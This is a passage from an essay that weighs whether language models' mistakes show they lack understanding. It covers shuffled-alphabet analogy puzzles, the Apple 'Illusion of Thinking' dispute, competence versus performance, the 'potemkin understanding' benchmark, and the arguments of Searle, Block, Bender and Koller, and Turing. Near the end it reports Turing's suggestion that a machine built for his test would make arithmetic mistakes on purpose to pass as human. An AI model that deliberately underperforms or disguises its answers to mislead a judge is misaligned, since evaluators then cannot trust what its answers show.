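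Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model might be relying on its familiarity with the alphabet and with puzzles like these, so they set similar puzzles in shuffled alphabets. In an alphabet that begins X, Y, L, K, W, for example, moving the last letter of XYL forward two places gives XYW. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

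Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also tested counting, which language models did badly. The sequence O, P, Q appears so often in a model's training text that the model does not need to count from O to Q. In a shuffled alphabet, it must work out each letter's position. People must also keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed list, so the extra demand hardly slows them down. Millière and Rathkopf, who retell the dispute, conclude more generally that a step that is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a machine. In their view, the step counts as an auxiliary demand if the failure arises in different parts of the system from those that produce its successes.

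To test this reply, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run short programs that could do the counting. It then solved the shuffled puzzles too. The programs could not have supplied the rule, so GPT-4 must have worked it out itself.

Counting probably explains many of the failures, but this explanation has two difficulties. First, Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, which suggests that they could at least read the list, although moving one place is easier than moving two. Second, they reported later in 2024 that GPT models did worse on a different puzzle, a grid of digits with a gap to fill, when the gap was not in its usual corner, even though moving the gap adds no counting. Both sides used models that OpenAI has since replaced, and how far those models could reason by analogy remains an open question.

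### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which drew far more public attention than either of these disputes. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and some people may not be together unless certain others are present.

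The models solved the easier versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write out less of their reasoning, though they were well short of their length limit. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The Apple researchers interpreted these results as showing a fundamental limit on how such models reason.

Within days Alex Lawsen posted a reply that listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen objected first to the length of the answers. Apple had required the models to list every move, and the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Apple allowed about 64,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, so the list would not fit even at two tokens a move. Some models had stopped early and written that the full list would be too long. Lawsen also objected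 that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had counted these puzzles as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one that worked.

Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The reply was still correct about the impossible puzzles, which are a serious flaw in a test. Its point about length explains less, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves fit easily. The program is not very good evidence either, since many programming textbooks contain one. Neither complaint explains why a model that could list the 31 moves for five disks failed on a version of River Crossing that takes only 11.

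Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran both puzzles again that July. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large are easier than their size suggests, because they are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then any number of pairs can cross by repeating one routine, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers let the models answer in stages, which eased the limit on answer length, but the models still went wrong at around eight disks.

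Apple's headline result was thus partly a product of the test. The Tower of Hanoi failures were largely real, at least for the models of early 2025. It is harder to say whether they show an inability to reason, because eight disks take 255 moves, and a person who knows the procedure might also lose her place. Apple published no human scores for comparison.

### Methods that people do not use

The second bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is that some critics dismiss a machine's success, even when it does as well as people, because it used a different method. They call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They care instead about how general the method is. In their view, a network can add if it has learned a procedure that works for any two numbers, even one quite unlike the procedure children learn at school. A network that had only stored a long list of sums would lack the ability, because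 it could not do a sum that was not on the list.

Schank's argument from the mechanism still largely holds, because he objected to counting words mainly because the method is not general enough to catch what a text leaves unsaid. It would be chauvinism to raise the same objection against a system that used an unfamiliar method but reliably caught what was unsaid.

Millière and Rathkopf respond to the objection that people are the right yardstick for models, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from what people have written. They agree that research has to start from the human case. But a definition of an ability that includes facts about human brains makes it impossible for a computer to have that ability, whatever it does, so no experiment could bear on the question.

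### Whether a language model has a hidden competence

Some linguists reject this defence because they doubt that language models have any competence apart from their performance. In a 2023 paper that Hu and Levy quote, Roni Katzir wrote that when such models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a complicated sentence can usually recover by rereading it slowly, which suggests that her memory was overloaded but her grammar was fine. Katzir argued that a model makes the same calculation every time it is used, and that extra time does not help it.

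Katzir and three colleagues later develop the point in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026). They discuss the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone can follow at first. Such sentences get harder with each added layer and easier with a pronoun in the innermost clause, which makes sense if the trouble lies in the reader's memory rather than in their knowledge of grammar. Ziv and colleagues find no corresponding division between knowledge and memory in the design or behaviour of language models.

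Ziv and colleagues also object to treating probability as a sign of grammatical knowledge. The sentence about the mouse is correct but very improbable. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is incorrect, but people are quite likely to say it because "cabinet" is next to the verb. A model that assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair may have learned only what is common. They do not think asking the model whether a sentence is correct is any better, since they see no reason to believe its answer reports any inner sense of correctness it may have.

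Katzir's claim that extra time does not help language models is wrong as a general claim. He made it before reasoning models came into use, and they do better on many problems when given more time. The model that changed its answer from "jars" to "glow sticks" needed only more computation. Ziv and colleagues make a narrower claim, that there is no reason to expect extra time or memory to change how models handle nested clauses and agreement. Lampinen's experiment does not refute this narrower claim, because he added examples rather than time.

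Ziv and colleagues are right to warn about probability, but the warning has less force when two sentences differ by a single word, since both are then about equally unusual in every other respect. They use such pairs themselves, though they call the standard "extremely lenient".

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "competence". The linguists mean a speaker's knowledge of grammar, as distinct from the memory and attention needed to use it. Millière and Rathkopf mean only that a system can do a task under ideal conditions, and a machine could have abilities in this sense without any human-like division between grammar and memory. Millière grants that a clumsy question or an unequal test is not quite what the linguists meant, but he thinks that cases of interference, in which one mechanism gets in the way of another, come closer. The looser sense is becoming more common. *Agentic Large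 Language Models*, a textbook for graduate students by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has a section on competence and performance.

### How to tell an obstacle from an excuse

A more practical worry is that the defence can excuse any failure. If a model gets a question wrong, its defender can blame the wording. If rewording the question does not help, she can blame the length of the answer or some interference that nobody has yet found. Someone could use the same reasoning to argue that a pocket calculator might understand language but lack a way to show it.

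Researchers can test an excuse for a model's errors by treating it as a prediction. Before the experiment, the person defending the model names the obstacle and says which errors it causes. Researchers then remove the obstacle and change as little else as possible. If the defender is right, those errors should largely disappear, while errors she attributes to something else should remain. The obstacle should also cause trouble in other tasks. For example, a model that fails at problems that use shuffled alphabets because it cannot count should also fail at plain counting.

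Researchers must also make sure that the help does not supply the missing ability, as an example containing the answer would and further training often does. Firestone describes image-labelling networks that relied on texture and called a cat with elephant skin an elephant. After researchers trained such networks on pictures in which texture was useless, the networks relied on shape and called it a cat. Firestone takes this to show that the networks had been capable of using shape all along. But retraining changed the networks, so the result shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape and gives little evidence of what the original ones could do.

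A defence of this kind can fail, as one of Firestone's examples shows. Chimpanzees that grow up among people do not learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. In the 1970s researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never picked up the grammar. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

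Firestone reaches a similar conclusion about a test in which image-labelling networks had to say whether two simple shapes were the same. The researchers had ruled out poor vision as the cause of the networks' failure. A restrictive list of labels could not explain it either, since people had to choose between the same two answers, and even ducklings and bees can do tasks of this kind. On one version, people learned the task from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

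## The case that machines misunderstand in ways people do not

An exam covers only a small part of a subject, but examiners use it to judge how well a candidate knows the rest. A driving examiner can usually tell from half an hour on the road whether a learner can cope with streets he will never see her on. This works because learners tend to make familiar mistakes, and he picks a route that brings those mistakes out.

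Developers now give language models many of the exams that people take. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* says that a good score normally shows that a person has the knowledge being tested, although some people are simply good at exams. The article adds that it is unclear what the same score shows about a model.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A machine that misunderstands in some other way might answer the same questions correctly without having grasped the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

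### How two questions can rule out every human mistake

The argument is about concepts, meaning rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because we can use it to sort poems, whereas Lincoln's year of birth is only a fact. The researchers define their terms roughly as follows.

1. X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to the concept, such as every poem that somebody might ask about.
2. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}. It gives 1 to each text that counts as valid and 0 to each text that does not.
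3. One interpretation, f*, is correct.
4. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and Fₗ is the set that language models might hold.
5. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that rules out every human misunderstanding. If f belongs to Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
6. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on all of S but not on all of X. Each text on which it disagrees is a potemkin.

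Suppose that a haiku is any poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that people get this wrong in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, which is the researchers' own example. Some think that any three lines will do, and others count 17 syllables but ignore the line breaks. An examiner shows a pupil two poems and asks whether each is a haiku:

- Poem A: Rain on the tin roof / the dog lifts his head to look / and goes back to sleep
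- Poem B: Rain on the old tin roof / the dog lifts up his head / and goes back to sleep

Poem A is a haiku. Poem B also has three lines and 17 syllables, but the syllables are split 6-6-5. A pupil who believes in 5-8-5 will reject poem A, and a pupil with either of the other misunderstandings will accept poem B. Only a pupil who knows the rule gets both right, so the two poems form a keystone set.

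Suppose that a model has learned the 5-7-5 rule but also accepts any poem with a frog in it, because a famous haiku is about a frog. No person believes this. The model judges both poems correctly but also calls a limerick about a frog a haiku, which makes the limerick a potemkin.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Poem A | Poem B | Frog limerick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 (correct) | yes | no | no |
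| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 | no (wrong) | no | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes (wrong) | no |
| Any 17 syllables | yes | yes (wrong) | no |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5, or any poem with a frog | yes | no | yes (wrong) |

The researchers conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models and people misunderstand concepts in the same ways. A weaker condition is enough, which is that models make only the kinds of mistakes people make, even if people also make others. The researchers accept that a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But its score does not guarantee that it will do well at other tasks that use the same concepts, which are usually what its users care about.

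They apply the argument to right answers, but it also weakens the evidence from wrong answers. A pupil who calls a limerick a haiku probably has very little idea what a haiku is. The model with the frog rule would make the same mistake and still sort nearly every other poem correctly. The teacher could infer a lot when a pupil wrote about Napoleon's telephone because she knew what sort of ignorance leads to that mistake. If machines misunderstand in their own ways, a critic who finds an absurd error in a chatbot's answer lacks that knowledge.

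Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes a related worry, that models often give the same answers as people for quite different reasons. It reports a test in which leading models judged how reliable some news headlines were and justified their verdicts. Even when the verdicts resembled people's, the justifications drew on which words usually occur together. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model's account of its reasons may not describe how it reached the verdict.

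### What the seven models got wrong

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Then they tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it.

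The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each defined every concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating new examples that met certain conditions, and editing examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" to rhyme with "out". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognize that they don't. In another case, it correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length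 that wasn't between 5 and 9, as the rule requires.

The potemkin rate is the share of such questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. It was 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, so 40% of those answers were wrong. The rate for classifying was 0.55, but this does not mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. A model that guesses at a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to make a rate of 1 equal to guessing. The models actually misclassified about 27% of the examples. (The version in the conference proceedings prints the overall rate for classifying as 0.44, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

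A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to read. The complaint is fair for the classification rates, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so its corrected figure of 20% for those tasks is too low.

The seven models' rates for generating average about 0.71 in game theory but only about 0.16 in psychology. Some of the game theory tasks were demanding. In one, the model had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs for two players, using no number twice, so that a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality might still need paper and several attempts. The task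 therefore has an auxiliary demand, and a wrong answer could come from a mistake in keeping track of the numbers. This part of the test also had only 63 answers, one from each model for each concept.

The grading of some other answers is debatable. The psychology questions included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists voted on which biases each writer showed. In a game theory question, John and Alexa choose what to wear on a date, and the model must change their payoffs to make the game symmetric. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a database of the benchmark's questions and answers, lists Gemini's answer as wrong. In the part displayed, Gemini gives John and Alexa equal payoffs whatever they both wear, which does make the game symmetric. The grading of the triangle and rhyme answers is not in doubt, but the researchers picked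 out those examples.

They also considered whether defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding, since a student may recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. They simulated a longer exam, in which a model had to define a concept and classify some examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it got ten further questions right. Models met that standard for 19% of concepts when the exam was the definition alone, and for 40% when it also included four examples.

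Mancoridis and colleagues call this increase modest, but the pass rate doubled, which suggests that a longer exam does select for understanding in models. Ten right answers in a row is also a strict standard, since a person who gets each question right 95% of the time would get all ten right in only about 60% of attempts.

### Models that reject their own examples

A model might get haiku wrong because it consistently follows a slightly different rule, like the pupil who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or because it follows no consistent rule. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had written was an example. If a model gives "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme) and later answers that they are not one, its answers are inconsistent.

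They doubled the share of contradictions, as they had for classifying, and called the result incoherence. Incoherence averaged 0.22 across nine models, which means contradictions in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.03. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, about the same as guessing, although it had made the fewest mistakes of the seven models in generating game theory examples.

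Agreeing with oneself is easier than it sounds when the text contains the answer, as several of the examples displayed by Stanford AIMS Lab do. One by o3-mini ends with the statement that it is "a non-example of strict dominance", so o3-mini only had to read its own label. GPT-4o misjudged a text that ended in much the same way, which is harder to excuse than misjudging a text without the answer in it.

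A coherent answer can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 tried to illustrate the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat a prize as certain although they must first get through a risky stage. It described one game with a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and another with a 75% chance of reaching a stage where the same prize was guaranteed. It then wrote that both games offered a 25% chance of winning. The second actually offers 75%, so most people would prefer it simply for the better odds. Claude later accepted this as a valid example, so the test counted its judgement as correct.

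The researchers also devised an automatic test that works for any subject. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that, so a model that approves of everything gains no advantage. The researchers count each grade that differs from the expected one as a potemkin.

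Claude Sonnet 4 generated a question about how two people are related if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong.

The average result was 0.62 after doubling, so the grades were unexpected in about 31% of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, but the test misses the mistake when the model approves a bad answer.

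| What the model had to do | Reported rate | Unscaled share |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognize its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

These last two tests probably don't measure the same defect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, yet they were among the three best at grading their own answers. o3-mini, which rarely contradicted itself, was worse than either at grading, with a rate of 0.66. A contradiction proves that the model made a mistake somewhere, but the mistake may have been a slip in a calculation or a badly worded question that the model wrote itself.

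The contradictions also don't fit well with the researchers' own definitions. An interpretation gives each text one fixed verdict, but a model that calls the same pair of words a slant rhyme one time but not another has no fixed verdict. The definitions also don't allow for slips. Corder's speaker, who knows the rule but breaks it when she is tired, would count as having the wrong interpretation.

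*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) suggests a reason that doesn't imply misunderstanding for why a model's writing can conflict with its own judgments. When a model writes, its word choice depends on how common a word is as well as whether it is correct. Asked to name an element, it will seldom write "oganesson" instead of "helium", even if it judges both correct. This preference for common words might also explain why a model writes a word that doesn't rhyme and then judges that it doesn't.

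### Nobody gave the questions to people

The researchers say that GPT-4o's combination of answers about the rhyme is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". This is an assumption, because they never gave people the same tasks. Economics students wrote some of the questions and psychologists labelled some of the examples, but nobody tested whether people who can define the 32 concepts can also use them. The researchers consider the objection that people might fail too, and reply with examples chosen to show mistakes that people typically would not make, which cannot show how often people would fail at the other tasks.

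The LessWrong post makes the same complaint and adds that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. It still guesses that people would miss fewer than 20 to 30% of the questions, and accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalize badly.

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already found that people can state a rule and still fail to follow it. According to Election Law Blog, he got the idea for his research from a news story about a poll worker who took 798 for an odd number and sent a voter to the wrong precinct. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Lupyan reported that some educated adults also take 798 for an odd number, including people who can state in full what makes a number even, and that they do so without any time limit. People also often deny that a triangle with three unequal sides is a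 triangle, and a sizeable minority think that 400 is more even than 798.

A person who can define "even" but calls 798 odd has made the same kind of mistake as GPT-4o did with the rhyme. A defender of the potemkin argument could reply that defining "even" is therefore not a keystone, and that a proper exam would also include a few numbers like 798. But then defining "haiku" may not be a keystone either, and the experiment depends on the assumption that it is.

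Lupyan's explanation is also close to what critics say about language models. He argues that people only approximate rules and never completely ignore the details of a particular case. For example, 798 looks odd because two of its three digits are odd. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Even or odd*, he said that our brains may be less well equipped for problems that depend purely on rules, though most of us would blame carelessness for calling 798 odd.

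The claim that people's mistakes are few and structured has better support. The subtraction bugs are good examples, although they explain only some of children's errors. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 adults added a series of numbers that came to 4,100. Of the 230 who got it wrong, 184 gave the answer 5,000. Their mistakes were predictable, as the argument requires. But more than three-quarters of the 300 adults got the sum wrong, even though they presumably knew how to add.

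None of this shows that people would do as badly as the models did. Only some of Lupyan's participants misjudged 798, and a running sum may lead people into errors that a haiku does not. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking people to define the concepts, then giving those who succeed the same questions the models got and marking their answers the same way.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on the models of 2026, so we don't know how much the rates have changed. The answers Stanford AIMS Lab displays come from the generation of models the researchers tested. Today's models are much stronger, and it would be surprising if they still failed as often to complete a rhyme.

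The original results offer one clue about the effect of training models to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built from the same base as DeepSeek-V3. It contradicted itself less often than V3, with an incoherence score of 0.04 compared with 0.13, and classified examples somewhat better. But it was no better at generating examples and was worse at editing them, with a failure rate of 0.52 compared with 0.36.

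*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter version of the incoherence test. It tells the model to avoid textbook examples and not to say whether its output is an example, so the model cannot later use a label to make its judgment consistent.

Language models show a similar gap between stating a fact and using it when they answer questions about other people's minds. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model may correctly say that she doesn't know about the mould, but then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measured this gap on a set of questions called SimpleToM. The models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on predicting or judging what characters do than on saying what the characters know. One Llama model scored 99.4% on what characters know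 and 27.5% on predicting or judging what they do.

Help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap. When a hint is enough, the model already had at least some of the ability, and the failure looks more like a student forgetting to use what she knows than like the frog rule.

Some errors by the latest models are ones that people would make too. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and two other models on documents that give common words a special meaning, as contracts often do. Without the definition, the models tended to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and their expressed confidence was not a reliable warning. In the contract tests, a model that had got a question wrong answered it correctly once it saw the definition. A new employee who had read the clause but not the definitions would probably make the same mistake.

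## The case that outputs alone cannot settle the matter

If a pupil copies her neighbour's exam paper, neither the right answers nor the mistakes show the examiner what she knows. Some philosophers think a computer's answers always leave the same doubt about whether it understands. In their view, two systems could give the same answers to every question although only one of them understood, so anyone who wants to know whether a system understands has to ask how it produces its answers.

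### Searle's Chinese room

Long before he criticized Watson, Roger Schank was the target of the best-known argument of this kind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program that Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger would say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions because his team had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story.

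Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what the story or his answers are about. He is doing everything that a computer answering the questions by such rules would do, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story at all, rather than understanding it less than a person does.

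Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send more characters into the room, and the man wouldn't know they came from a camera.

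Searle's answer, that the man could memorize the rules and still not understand Chinese, is less decisive than he thought. It assumes that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, the man would know. Those who think the whole system understands Chinese can reject that assumption and say that the memorized rules form a second system, which has little to do with the one that speaks English. Searle accused them of begging the question, and they could say the same of him. Both sides agree about every answer that comes out of the room, so more answers would not resolve their disagreement.

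### Block's table of replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a much simpler machine that is harder to credit with understanding. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers with unlimited time who record every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows.

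1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Credit for any clever pun it made would belong to the programmer who had thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems to be a genius to people who don't know his method.

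Block drew a narrower conclusion than Searle, who held that no program could be enough for understanding. Block ruled out only one kind of process, a very simple search through an enormous memory. He allowed that a computer with its own means of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and so could Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its workings. Block had considered one possible giveaway, that a machine using a table written last year could not discuss this week's news. Block's reply was that a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years would have the same trouble and could still be intelligent.

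### The size of the table and Dennett's reply

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation has only 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings. Most of them are gibberish, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table that used one atom for each string would need that many for the 20-word strings alone, since 10,000²⁰ is 10⁸⁰. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations.

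The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this objection when Block presented his argument at a conference in 1978. As Block reports it, Dennett wanted to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without the number of possibilities to search growing out of control. No system that could actually exist would get through a long, probing conversation by looking up its replies, so a real system that did must be doing something cleverer. In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett (2004) argued that people badly underestimate how hard such a conversation is for a machine. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he defended judging machines by what they do as ordinary scientific practice, since thinking should have observable effects even if the thinking itself can't be observed.

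Other writers have also argued from the size of the table. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that no memorizing machine could pass a proper test of conversation. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that human minds are not tables because people can hold conversations that no table in the universe could store.

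Block replied that his machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. If intelligence were only the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction in terms. Block could describe such a machine without contradiction, so intelligence must be something more. He added that Dennett's amended definition sets a condition on how the machine works inside, and so concedes Block's main point.

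Block and Dennett both seem to be right, because they were answering different questions. Block showed that sensible replies are not the same as intelligence, but they can still be very good evidence of it in the real world, as Dennett showed, at least against the possibility that a system has stored all its replies. To use this evidence, an examiner must know something about the inside of the system, namely roughly how much it can store.

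Language models pass this test easily. Even a model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers could not hold the table for a four-word conversation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so is no help with 13 × 12. Language models regularly answer questions nobody has asked before, so they cannot be working from a plain list of questions and answers.

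But Block also suggested a simpler machine, closer to what critics of language models have in mind. People misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a small table with some tricks. He was thinking of ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions, and was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. A mixture of memorized passages and shortcuts could be small enough to build, so Dennett's point about size does not rule it out.

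### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this sort of reasoning to language models. In their story, which van Duijn and colleagues retell, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it has nothing useful to say, because it has never come across a bear or anything else the messages are about. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn what it means, however large the system becomes.

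Unlike Searle's room, the octopus gives answers that reveal its lack of understanding. This makes the story awkward as an argument about language models, because a current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that a chatbot has learned from countless human descriptions of bears, while the octopus had only the messages on one cable. But if no amount of text can teach meaning, a chatbot that gives good advice understands no more than one that gives bad advice. In that case, the octopus's failure with the bear makes the story more vivid but doesn't strengthen the argument.

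van Duijn and colleagues describe several replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, as with "justice" or "prime number", which nobody learns by pointing at one. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has a history of using the name. A language model might inherit the reference of words from that community too. Ellie Pavlick thinks that researchers should settle the question by examining what models have learned. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues did this in 2021 with colour words. They found that models trained only on text arrange these words internally in a way that resembles how people perceive colours.

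The colour result suggests that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story implies. It doesn't show that the models know what red looks like, since a person born blind can also learn that orange is closer to red than to green. The story also fits current systems less well, because many of them learn from images as well as text. Some also act on computers and get feedback from what they do, such as an error when they try to open a file they have deleted.

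### Why these arguments do not help a critic who has found a mistake

The man in Searle's room could answer questions about hamburgers for years without an error and still understand no Chinese. If he misread a rule and handed out the wrong character, the people outside would get a foolish answer, but his understanding would be the same. Similarly, Block's programmers could include Aunt Bertha's muddles in the table without making the machine any less intelligent.

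The Dylan mistake therefore does not help a critic who relies on Searle, because she would have to say that Watson understood nothing even if it had named protest as Dylan's great theme. Schank could not comfortably use Searle's argument, since Searle had aimed it at Schank's own work and thought that no sort of program could understand. Schank's complaint was only that IBM had built the wrong sort.

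If perfect answers would not prove that a system understands, it does not follow that mistakes prove it doesn't. Block discusses separate reasons why an intelligent system might answer badly or not at all. It might be paralysed or believe that acting intelligently was against its interests.

Answers can still be evidence of understanding without proving it. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw that judgement only on learning that a program produced the behaviour. A critic may likewise treat a mistake as evidence against understanding, while accepting that better information could overturn it. But the critic must then explain why a system that understood would have been unlikely to make that mistake, and Searle's argument does not provide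 that explanation.

### Turing's wrong sum

Alan Turing thought that a machine could make mistakes and still think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his sample dialogue, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

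Turing didn't comment on the mistake, but it looks like a human one. Someone adding by hand would get 105621 if they forgot to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds. Later in the paper, he considered the objection that a judge could identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic, and answered that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. The judge therefore cannot tell from the wrong sum whether a person forgot to carry or a machine worked out the right answer and then changed a digit.

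Turing also distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as intended but produces a false statement. He saw no reason why a machine could not make errors of conclusion. A machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence, as scientists do, is bound to get some of them wrong.

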